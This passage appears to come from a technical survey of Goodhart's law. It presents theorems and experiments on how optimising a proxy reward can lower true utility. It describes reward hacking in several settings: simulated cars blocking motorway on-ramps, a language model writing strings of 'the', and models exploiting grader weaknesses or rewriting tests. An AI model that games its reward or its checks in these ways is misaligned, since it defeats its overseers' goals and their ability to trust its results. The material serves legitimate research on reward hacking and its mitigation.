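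These definitions show which utilities are exempt from this kind of catastrophe. If baseline value is no higher than orthogonal value, replacing the world with an arbitrary one loses nothing on average. The information bound also does not apply when the contemporary value is no higher than q, because no threshold t can then lie between them. This formalises Isnasene's idea that failure requires an unusually high utility to lose.

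Suppose people on the grid start near the bad square instead of the good one and can't move. By symmetry, their baseline value is about −4.1, so an arbitrary course of events, which is worth zero, would be an improvement. Marklund and colleagues call such cases contrived, but the cases seem less contrived for one person in terrible circumstances than for humanity as a whole. Someone who wants maximum entropy is also an exception, because an arbitrary arrangement of matter is already close to what they want.

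A Minecraft player who wants a completely empty map is a harder case. If the simplest distribution always produces an empty map, orthogonal value equals the maximum of U and the player can't lose anything. If it instead fills every cell at random, the player could lose almost everything. So whether a simple goal like this is exempt can depend on exactly how we define an arbitrary world.

The exemption also holds only on average. Even if people start near the bad square, an agent that maximises the negative of U will take them the rest of the way there.

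A utility can also tolerate more errors in its proxy if it gives many states the highest possible value. Cross and colleagues prove this for worlds with finitely many states, where the utility U and the proxy V both lie between 0 and 1. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it always drives U to its lowest value. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, diverting one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. A proxy that gives the crash a value of 1 but otherwise matches U is wrong about only one state in four, but an agent maximising it will always choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and one wrong value could still make the proxy catastrophic.

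This works because no state has a true utility of 1. If some states did, a proxy that left even one of them at 1 would give the agent no reason to prefer the crash. A catastrophic proxy must therefore be wrong about every perfect state and at least one of the worst states. (The exact result requires U to take at least three different values.) In a world with 1,000 states, one error is enough if no state is perfect, but at least 301 are needed if 300 are perfect.

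## Theorems about random error in the proxy

A proof that a bad policy exists doesn't show how often an agent will end up with one. Other theorems assume that U and e are random and describe what happens to U on average.

Suppose an employer ranks many applicants by a test score. Each score V is the applicant's ability U plus an error e, which includes luck on the day. To optimise V, the employer keeps only the applicants who score above a threshold m, then raises m. The mean ability of those who remain is E(U | V > m). Goodhart failure means that, as m rises towards the highest attainable score, this mean ends below its value with no threshold, which is the mean ability of all applicants.

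This test is more lenient than the definition of a safe pair, which covers every way of pushing V to its limit. In the test, the options come from a fixed distribution, and only the average of those above the threshold counts.

### Why the tails matter

A random quantity has a light tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, and a heavy tail if the probability falls more slowly. The normal distribution (the bell curve) has a light tail, while a power law, such as a quantity that exceeds x with probability 1/x², has a heavy one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives financial returns as a real-world example of a heavy tail.

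When a sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is extreme, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. Suppose each exceeds x with probability 1/x². The probability that both exceed 50 is 1 in 6.25 million, but the probability that at least one exceeds 100 is about 1 in 5,000. If the quantities are instead normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both exceeding 5 is about 5 billion times as likely as at least one exceeding 10.

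A very high V can therefore come from a high U, a high e or some of each, depending on the tails. If e is independent of U, an option with true utility u passes the threshold with probability P(e > m − u). The next table compares an option with U = 1 to an option with U = 0, and gives the number of times more likely the better option is to pass:

| Distribution of the error | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
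| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 14,800 | about 310 million |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Power law, P(e > x) = 1/x² | 1.23 | 1.11 |

With normal error, raising the threshold favours good options more and more strongly. With exponential error, their advantage stays the same. With power-law error, it disappears, because an error large enough to reach m = 20 could almost as easily have been one unit larger.

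When the error is independent of U, a better option is always at least as likely to pass the proxy threshold as a worse one, so selection can't lower mean U. Goodhart failure in this average sense is therefore impossible however heavy the tails are, though the tails do determine how much selection helps.

### Results for independent errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and Kwa and colleagues, have worked out the limit for most combinations of tails. In the last three rows, P(U > x) falls like 1/xʲ and P(e > x) falls like 1/xᵏ, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

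| Error | True utility | Mean U as m rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Grows in proportion to m |
| Lighter than every exponential | Any distribution with a finite mean and no upper limit | Grows without limit |
| Exponential | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Settles between 0.5 and 1 |
| Power law | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Returns to its starting value, 0.5 |
| Power law, k greater than j | Power law | Grows in proportion to m |
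| Power law, k less than j by under 1 | Power law | Grows without limit, but more slowly than m |
| Power law, k less than j by over 1 | Power law | Returns to its starting value |

In the exponential case, mean U stays constant once m reaches 1, at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and about 0.58 if the average error is 1.

Kwa and colleagues prove that mean U returns to its starting value for a much wider class of heavy-tailed errors, provided that U has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. They call this result catastrophic because an enormous amount of optimisation achieves nothing. It is still a shortfall rather than a failure, because mean U does not end up below its starting value.

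As selection gets stricter, mean U typically rises before it falls back, so moderate selection can be much better than extreme selection. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb based on the correlation between U and V across all options. If the correlation is 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normal errors allow much stricter selection. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of U's, V remains a useful guide until selection is stricter than about one option in 10²¹.

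El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that U and V can become negatively correlated among the top options, which they call the strong form of the law. Suppose P(e > x) falls like 1/x³, so that errors above x average 1.5x. With a threshold of m = 10, options with U = 0 need an error above 10 to pass, and those that pass have an average V of 15. Options with U = 1 need an error above only 9, and those that pass have an average V of 14.5. The worse options that pass have a higher average V, even though mean U among all the options that pass is still higher than it was before selection.

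They were unable to analyse log-normal errors (errors whose logarithm is normally distributed) and relied on numerical calculations. In one of these, with U uniform between 0 and 1, mean U rose, fell and rose again to a new high. Kwa and colleagues' theorem covers log-normal errors, so mean U must eventually fall back to 0.5, though perhaps only at thresholds too extreme to calculate reliably.

One remedy is to combine several proxies with independent errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average is as heavy-tailed as its worst component, and suggest using methods from robust statistics instead. The median is a simple example. If three proxies each have an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², the tail of their average error still falls like 1/x². The median error exceeds x only if at least two of the three errors do, which happens with probability about 3/x⁴. If the tail of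 U falls like 1/x³·⁵, selecting on any single proxy or on the average eventually achieves nothing, but selecting on the median raises mean U without limit.

### Penalties for straying from a base policy

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually also penalise it for moving away from a base policy π₀, in the hope of keeping it where the reward is accurate. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each thing the new policy π might do, take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π₀, then average these logarithms over what π actually does. The model is trained to maximise

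E(V | π) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can't limit V if V is heavy-tailed under the base policy. For any target, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. The policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy, but makes extremely high values of V slightly more likely.

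Suppose that V exceeds x with probability 1/x² under the base policy, for x of at least 1, so that its mean is 2. Each row of the table describes a policy that raises the probability of exceeding a threshold t and otherwise leaves the distribution's shape alone:

| t | Probability that V > t under π₀ | Under π | Rise in mean V | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | about 200 | 1.06 |
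| 1 million | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10,000 | about 200 | 0.0017 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10 million | about 200 | 0.0000024 |

The gain stays the same while the penalty shrinks towards zero. By contrast, if V were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its mean by 200 would require a divergence of at least 20,000.

The result applies to language models because each step adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the error is heavy-tailed but the true utility U is light-tailed, the mean of the proxy V can grow without limit while the mean of U ends up no higher than under the base policy.

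Whether mean U also falls below its starting value depends on how bad the rare outcomes are, because a small KL divergence limits how often the policy does something unusual but not how much harm it does then. In the table's last row, the policy changes its behaviour only once in 10 million attempts, so mean U barely moves if the worst plausible outcome is a useless answer. But if an outcome with a V of 2 billion also has a U of −2 billion, mean U falls by about 200.

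The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β is more likely to make both the reward and the divergence very large, which may allow U to increase. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence at a set level, as some developers do. For example, a model might be able to adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits use up more of the permitted divergence, so the model has to reduce divergence elsewhere. Exploiting the error less often would reduce the reward a lot, but lowering the quality of ordinary answers would barely reduce it.

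If the error is light-tailed and independent of U, and U has no upper limit, the best policy's mean U grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls towards zero.

A designer can also cap the reward, so that rare extreme values earn little or no extra reward. This has drawbacks when the true utility is itself heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades shares for a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap that preserves the ranking of applicants, such as arctan(V), also makes no difference when an employer selects them by threshold.

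### The tails of real reward models

To test whether this happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (Pythia) and one with 7 billion (Starling). They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards for the written texts were roughly normally distributed, as were Pythia's rewards for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random tokens was ambiguous.

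Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for texts to which Starling would give unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the mean reward by only about 0.026. With the same divergence, a developer could raise the reward far more by keeping only the best one in 630,000 ordinary answers.

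This is decent evidence that the two reward models had light tails, but weaker evidence about their errors. U and e could both have heavy tails that cancel out in V, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and larger reward models may behave differently.

Simulations with invented distributions agreed with the theorems. Kwa and colleagues drew up to 65,536 options at a time, each with an independent U and e, and kept the one with the highest V. With normal error, the chosen option's U kept rising as they drew more options. With most of the heavy-tailed errors, it peaked between 100 and 1,000 options, then declined. With the heaviest-tailed error they tried, it never rose noticeably above its starting value.

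They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on a deliberately flawed proxy. A reward model's score stood in for U, and the error was a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Despite a KL penalty, the model ended up writing long strings of "the", and V exceeded a billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this.

Experiments have found that optimising a reward model often doesn't keep improving U. It should if real reward models have light tails and light-tailed independent errors are harmless. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors aren't independent of U.

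### When the error depends on the true utility

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They distinguish four outcomes, based on the mean of U among options with V > m and on the correlation between U and V among those same options:

| Outcome | Correlation as m rises | Mean U as m rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its highest possible value |
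| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its highest possible value |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level that is lower than its highest possible value |
| Strong | Any | Approaches its lowest possible value |

The categories overlap. A correlation can stay positive while approaching zero, and every strong case also counts as weak. The weak category includes shortfalls as well as failures in which U falls below its starting value but not all the way to its minimum. "Strong" is stricter here than in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper, where a negative correlation was enough.

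The simplest case is when U and e are jointly normal with mean zero. Let a be the variance of U, b the variance of e, and c their covariance, which is negative if higher U tends to come with lower e. The covariance of U and V is then a + c, and the variance of V is a + b + 2c. For jointly normal quantities, the mean of U at a given V is V multiplied by the first of these and divided by the second. When m is large, nearly all the options above the threshold are only just above it, so

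E(U | V > m) ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between U and V among these options falls like

(a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²)).

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, mean U grows like 0.8m and the correlation falls like 4.47/m. The correlation falls because the remaining options have almost the same V, while their U still varies with a standard deviation of about 0.9. This outcome is benign because the remaining options all have high U, even though V is no longer much use for choosing between them.

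Changing the variances and the covariance gives very different results:

| a | b | c | Correlation of U and V among all options | Growth of mean U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.71m |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.8m |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.88 | 1.25m |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.2m |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.35 | −0.25m |

In the third row, U grows faster than the proxy, much as it did with Armstrong's mirror utility. In the last row, the mean of U falls without limit, so Goodhart failure can occur even when both tails are light.

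The main version of Majka and El-Mhamdi's result doesn't cover the last row, because it requires U to have a larger variance than e. An appendix derives the same formula without this condition. The condition guarantees a good outcome because the covariance c can't be larger in size than √(ab), which is less than a whenever b is less than a, so a + c is positive.

However, anyone with a reasonable amount of data would foresee the failure in the last row and reject the proxy. Mean U falls only if a + c is negative, and in that case U and V are already negatively correlated among all the options. As long as everything is jointly normal, a proxy that has correlated positively with U in the past will keep raising mean U, however strongly someone optimises it.

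### Failures that past data would not reveal

Other kinds of dependence are more deceptive. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which U is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except when U lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of U. Even so, extreme values of V nearly all come from the noisy middle range, so mean U can't keep growing. (Kwa and colleagues say that it returns to 0. In fact it approaches 1, because the best options in the noisy range need the smallest errors to pass.)

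Moving the noisy range turns this shortfall into a failure. Suppose that the error is zero except when U lies between −3 and −1. The correlation between U and V among all options is 0.78, so V looks like a good proxy. But among the roughly one in 1,800 options that score above m = 4, mean U is already about −1, compared with 0 before selection. It stays around −1 however high the threshold goes, because the highest-scoring options are mediocre or bad ones with large positive errors.

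Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example takes this further. U has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and options with lower U tend to have larger errors. For an option with true utility u, the probability that the error exceeds x is

exp(−u(xᵏ − 1)), for x of at least 1.

The smallest possible error is 1. Averaged over all options, the error exceeds x with probability 1/xᵏ, which is a power law. Among options whose error exceeds x, the mean of U is also 1/xᵏ. When the threshold m is large, almost every option above it is there because of its error, so their mean U falls like 1/mᵏ towards its lowest possible value.

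A larger k means a lighter tail, so in this example a lighter tail makes U fall faster. At m = 10, mean U is about 0.01 if k = 2 and about 0.001 if k = 3. This reverses the pattern for independent errors, but the reversal depends on measuring optimisation by the threshold. The fraction of options that pass the threshold is also about 1/mᵏ, so the same threshold is more selective when the tail is lighter. Someone who keeps the top 1% of options gets a mean U of about 0.01 whatever k is.

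El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which mean U falls without limit. U is never positive, and at every level of U the error has a mean of zero and the same variance. But the error's tail is slightly heavier when U is lower, so the worst options eventually dominate. Mean U falls roughly like the square root of the logarithm of m. It starts at −1 and wouldn't reach −10 until m was around 10⁴⁵, so the loss would hardly matter in practice.

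El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system is more realistic. A user's taste gradually shifts towards whatever the system has shown them, and the proxy underestimates this effect because it gives the user's original taste the weight of 50 past recommendations instead of the correct 5. They compared 100,000 versions of the system that differed in how strongly they reacted to feedback. The correlation between U and V was 0.8. The highest U was 56,539, but the version with the highest V, 61,099, had a U of only 986. The errors appeared to be heavy-tailed, which they suspect is common when a system changes the people or the environment it is judged on.

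### Is strong failure the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong failure is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems that developers keep optimising. In strong failure, U and V become negatively correlated and further optimisation lowers mean U, possibly without limit. They say that avoiding this requires the error to have a lighter tail than U. Nobody can check this condition, because nobody can write down U. They also consider it unlikely to hold, since people's preferences are complex and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Because nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

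*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion from the amount of information a proxy must contain, but Maier and colleagues rely mainly on the results about tails. Those results are weaker than their argument requires. With independent errors, a heavier error tail can make mean U fall from its peak, but never below its starting value. Mean U can fall below that value only if the errors depend on U in such a way that options with extreme errors are worse than average. A heavy tail doesn't imply this dependence, and the jointly normal case shows that a light tail doesn't rule it out. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

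If we know nothing about how the error e relates to U, we have no more reason to think options with extreme errors are unusually bad than unusually good. Armstrong's calculation with opposite errors implies the same. Not knowing which outcome to expect is a reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst one by default.

The point about unconstrained dimensions is more convincing, because it concerns the error itself rather than our ignorance of it. If extreme values of V use up resources that people need for other things, options with extreme errors will tend to be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe when this happens. Similarly, if most arbitrary changes to the world would make it worse, an option that V overrates for arbitrary reasons will probably be worse than the status quo. These are good reasons to expect harm in many cases, but they depend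 on what people value and what the proxy omits, as the examples with two goods showed.

Even if failure isn't the default, a modest probability of severe and irreversible harm could justify stopping optimisation early, particularly when the first part provides most of the benefit.

### What this means for the true utility

The same true utility can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose that U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

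| Error | Limit of mean U |
|---|---|
| Independent, normal | Grows without limit |
| Independent, power law | Returns to 0 |
| Normal with standard deviation 2 when U is between −3 and −1, otherwise zero | −1 |
| Jointly normal with U, variance 4, covariance −1.5 | Falls without limit |

The distribution of U is identical in every row, so no property of that distribution can make a proxy harmless. The result depends on the joint distribution of U and e, especially on how good the options with the largest errors are. A lower limit on U still limits the loss, and if errors are independent, a heavier upper tail on U makes it more likely that an extreme V reflects a good option.

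None of these outcomes depends on a discontinuity. Let a state of the world be two observable numbers, x and y, with U = x and V = x + y, which are both continuous. If x and y are independent and normal with equal variances, selecting for high V raises both x and y without limit, and mean U grows like m/2. This contradicts Isnasene's claim, at least on average, because U improves even though the proxy and the observed world both change without limit. The noise in the third row of the table switches on abruptly, but if it instead built up gradually to a peak at U = −2 and then faded away, mean U would approach −2.

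Optimising the proxy V = x + y can still make the true utility U = x arbitrarily low. An agent that can set x and y directly could reach V = m with x = −m and y = 2m, so U falls as m grows. Random selection avoids such states only because they are far rarer than states in which x and y are both about m/2.

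## Experiments on when proxy optimisation goes wrong

The theorems about policies and random error show that U can fall under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. To find out, researchers build environments in which they know both U and V, train an agent on V alone, and measure how U changes.

### Randomly generated worlds

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated more than a thousand small worlds. These included grids up to 14 squares wide, worlds with a cliff that the agent might slip off, branching trees, and worlds with up to 512 randomly connected states. In each world they drew two reward functions at random, then used one as U and mixtures of the two in different proportions as proxies.

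They measured the distance between U and V as the angle between the directions in which changing the visit counts raises each one fastest. Each has a single such direction because expected reward is linear in the visit counts. When the angle is zero, U and V rank all policies identically. When it is 90 degrees, moving in V's direction doesn't change U.

The experiments varied the optimisation pressure by giving the agent a bonus for acting at random and gradually reducing it. The agent ignores V when the bonus is huge and follows the best policy for V when there is almost no bonus. A different way of adding randomness gave nearly the same results.

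U ended below its peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 experiments. These include every Goodhart failure, along with some shortfalls that were not Goodhart failures, so the failure rate was at most 19.3%. However, the experiments started from an almost random policy, which usually has little utility to lose. An agent that started from a good policy might have failed more often.

The drops were also small on average. In a follow-up experiment, Karwowski and colleagues found that the drop grew with the angle between U and V, but on their fitted line it was only a few per cent of the gap between the worst and best policies, even for distant proxies. U peaked later when the proxy was closer to it. Agents that cared less about the future had slightly smaller drops, and the number of states made no significant difference.

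Nearly all of these pairs were hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, yet about four in five showed no drop.

### Why U turns downwards

Isnasene's example with two goods shows the geometry behind these drops. An agent starts at x = 2 and y = 10, with V = x and a pool of 20. At first it can move straight in V's direction, and U rises as long as the angle between U and V is less than 90 degrees. At x = 10 it reaches the boundary x + y = 20 and has to move along it, gaining x and losing y.

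What happens next depends on two angles, the one between V and U, and the one between V and the line perpendicular to the boundary:

| | U = x + 2y | U = 2x + y |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between V and U | 63° | 27° |
| Angle between V and the perpendicular | 45° | 45° |
| Change in U before the boundary | 22 to 30 | 14 to 30 |
| Change in U along the boundary | 30 to 20 | 30 to 40 |

U can fall along a boundary only if its angle to V is larger than the perpendicular's. (In more than two dimensions U may keep rising even then, depending on which way it points.)

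In a world with finitely many states and actions, the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. An agent that follows the steepest route to higher V may run into one face after another, and U might start to fall each time the agent changes direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that V rises no faster, per unit of distance, on each new stretch of the route than on the one before. The agent's direction therefore gets further from the direction in which V increases fastest, so U is more likely to fall late in optimisation than early.

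### The cost of stopping early

This geometry gives a stopping rule. If a designer knows that the angle between U and V is at most θ, the agent should stop as soon as V's rate of increase per unit of distance is less than sin θ times what it would be without a boundary.

Along the boundary in the example, V rises at 71% of its unobstructed rate. If the designer knows only that U is within θ = 63 degrees of V, then sin θ is 0.89. The rate is below this threshold, so the agent stops at x = y = 10. This is the best point on its route if U = x + 2y, but if U = 2x + y, then U is 30 there and the agent could have reached 40. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 27 degrees, sin θ would be only 0.45 and the agent would continue.

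In the experiments, this rule prevented every drop, but the cost was high:

| World | Average true reward lost | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Other grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% |

The rule gives up a lot of utility because it guards against a loss under every U within the permitted angle. Going slightly past the stopping point would raise most of these possible utilities and lower almost none. The rule also offers no protection if the designer underestimates the angle, and estimating the angle requires some information about U.

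Optimisation doesn't have to stop permanently if the designer can get better information. Karwowski and colleagues prove that an agent can reach the best policy for U if it pauses whenever its proxy becomes too unreliable, gets a more accurate one, and then continues. The proof requires the replacement proxies to become arbitrarily accurate. This procedure formalises the idea of changing the proxy over time, and the geometry shows when a change is due.

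### A household with misjudged values

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the errors in V had no particular meaning. A simple model of shopping shows which kinds of error do the most harm.

An agent divides a household's budget among several goods. The true utility U is the sum of c × log f over all the goods, where c is the importance of a good and f is the fraction of the budget spent on it. The best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its importance. The proxy V has the same form but uses the agent's estimates of c, so the agent spends in proportion to those estimates.

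Suppose ten goods are equally important. If the agent undervalues one of them by a factor of 100, U ends about 3.6 below its best value. If it overvalues one by a factor of 100, U ends about 19.3 below, because the agent takes money from the other nine. If V leaves a good out entirely, the agent spends nothing on it, and U falls without limit because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes that have no lower bound.

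In simulations with randomly chosen households and errors, plans with a higher V had a higher average U throughout the ranking when a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 3. When the typical error was a factor of about 20, average U rose until roughly the 95th percentile of V and then fell sharply, so choosing a plan at the 95th percentile was better than choosing the one with the highest V.

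This reversal was stronger when there were few goods of similar importance. The average loss compared with the best plan follows a different pattern. With k goods, it is roughly

k × (σ²/2) × e^(η²/2),

where σ and η are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the errors and of the goods' importance. It therefore grows with the number of goods and with the differences between them. A household can lose a lot by relying on V even if a higher V is always better on average.

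A similar simulation tested a proxy learned from examples. A person ranked 20 states of a five-dimensional world, with small mistakes, and the agent fitted a utility function to the ranking. Among 1,000 new states, the one with the highest V was in the top tenth for U about a quarter of the time. It was also in the bottom fifth about a quarter of the time, compared with 20% for a state chosen at random. With only 100 trials, that difference could easily be chance, but a proxy this unreliable would be dangerous if bad states were catastrophic.

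### Reward models as stand-ins for true utility

Nobody can write down U for a conversation with a language model, so in 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold" reward model as U. They trained other reward models to imitate it and optimised a language model against the imitations. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the gold score typically rose and then fell, and the fall was gentler when the imitation was larger or had more training data.

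Many researchers have since adopted this design, including Wolf and colleagues in their study of repeated updates. Its main weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a larger reward model as U and a smaller one as V. In their other environments they also trained an agent directly on U to see how well it could do, but they didn't do this for the language model because enough optimisation could exploit the larger reward model too. A policy that scores well on both reward models may be exploiting an error they share.

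The design also limits how an agent can cheat. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things a model can exploit: superficial features such as length, shortcuts that skip the reasoning, weaknesses of the grader, and the environment, such as the tests that check a program. A model that only writes text for a fixed reward model can't rewrite the tests, so we can't infer from a gentle decline in the gold score how a model with access to the grading software would behave.

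### Proxies that correlate with true utility

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition of reward hacking, which is nearly the same as Goodhart failure, in five environments. In each, they chose a base policy to represent ordinary behaviour, confirmed that V and U were positively correlated under it, and checked whether maximising V lowered U below the base policy's level.

In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. U is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy V rewards high average speed. The cars maximised V by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Of the other proxies, one ignored the political cost of pandemic restrictions, one put the price of insulin ahead of a patient's health, one came from the smaller reward model, and one gave a robot credit for standing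 where all its tomatoes appeared to be watered.

The table shows median U over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin:

| Environment | Base policy | V without a penalty | V with a χ² penalty | Training on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
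| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Maximising V without a penalty caused Goodhart failure in all five settings. The rate was much lower in the generated worlds, but the two results are consistent because Laidlaw and colleagues chose settings where reward hacking was already known. We can't infer from either figure how often a carefully chosen proxy fails in practice.

The χ² (chi-squared) penalty in the table measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's. For each thing the new policy does, divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy and subtract 1, then average over what the new policy does. Let r be the correlation between U and V, and measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy. As long as the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does,

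gain in U ≥ (gain in V − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

With r = 0.8, a policy that has a χ² of 1 and raises V by 0.9 must raise U by at least 0.375. If r is the cosine of an angle θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ. With distance measured by √χ², U is sure to rise if V gains more than sin θ per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has the same form.

The χ² penalty also avoids a problem with the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues described a series of policies that each raised mean V by about 200 while their KL divergence shrank towards zero. The χ² divergence of those policies stays at about 10,000. But in the language-model experiment, the difference between the penalties was small. U was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, and the KL runs varied by more than that gap.

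The choice of what to penalise mattered more. Penalising changes in the policy's choices, as developers of language models usually do, didn't improve on the base policy in the insulin and pandemic environments. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change in behaviour, but over many doses it can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visit counts depends on the glucose levels the patient reaches.

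Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest U, which a designer who can't measure U couldn't identify. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore set the strength without using U. Their method considers every U that has the assumed correlation with V, and looks for the policy whose worst case is best. Measured as before, the gain in the worst case is

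r × (gain in V) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in V)²).

The second square root is the part of the policy's movement perpendicular to V. In the example with r = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain in U from 0.375 to about 0.46.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues', measuring U relative to the base policy, which scores zero in every column:

| Environment | U, Laidlaw | Worst case, Laidlaw | U, Liu | Worst case, Liu |
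|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | −19,600 | 12.7 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | −5.3 million | 1.3 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | −1.8 | 5.4 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | −1.5 | 4.6 | −1.4 |

The new method had a better worst case in all five environments, but a lower actual U in three of them. As with early stopping, guarding against utility functions that people don't have meant losing some actual utility.

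All the worst cases are negative, though copying the base policy would guarantee zero. The training therefore didn't find the policy that the formula recommends, and none of these policies is guaranteed to avoid failure. A variant that assumes U is a weighted sum of the features in V achieved positive worst cases of 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. Leaving out a variable is harder to guard against than giving it the wrong weight, since these worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues allowed U to depend on features missing from V, such as commuting time or political cost.

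### Errors that help

In the tomato environment, training on the penalised proxy led to a higher U than training on U itself. An agent may fail to find the best policy even with a perfect reward, so an error in V can sometimes help it learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains one way this happens.

Suppose a model can give an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.8, or bad answers worth −1. At first it gives the excellent answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20%, and bad answers otherwise, so its average reward is −0.62. In the simplest version of the usual training method, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The push is about 0.016 for the excellent answer and 0.28 for the mediocre one. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and then learns very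 slowly because it hardly ever tries anything else.

If V instead wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average reward is −0.98, so the push towards the excellent answer is about 0.02, while the mediocre answer becomes less likely. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

If V is wrong only about answers that the model almost never gives, training on V for a limited time produces nearly the same policy as training on U. This qualifies the result of Cross and colleagues, in which a single narrow spike in V leads a perfect maximiser to the worst possible state. A model that starts with almost no chance of reaching the spike may not find it. But the guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer. Every experiment applies only a limited amount of optimisation, so a proxy that looks harmless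 in one could still fail in a longer run.

Because errors have such different effects, a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 13 reward models, using another reward model as U. They compared how often each proxy ranked answers correctly with how much U rose in training. The correlation was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore some harmless errors.

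### Bounded and all-or-nothing proxies

All the proxies in Karwowski and colleagues' generated worlds were bounded, and their expected values were continuous functions of the visit counts. U still fell in almost a fifth of the experiments, so a bounded, continuous V isn't enough to prevent a drop in U. Every run ends after finitely many steps, so no experiment can fully test Isnasene's proxy, which grows without limit. The run in which Kwa and colleagues' model wrote "the" until V exceeded a billion comes closer, but that proxy still had a maximum for texts of a given length.

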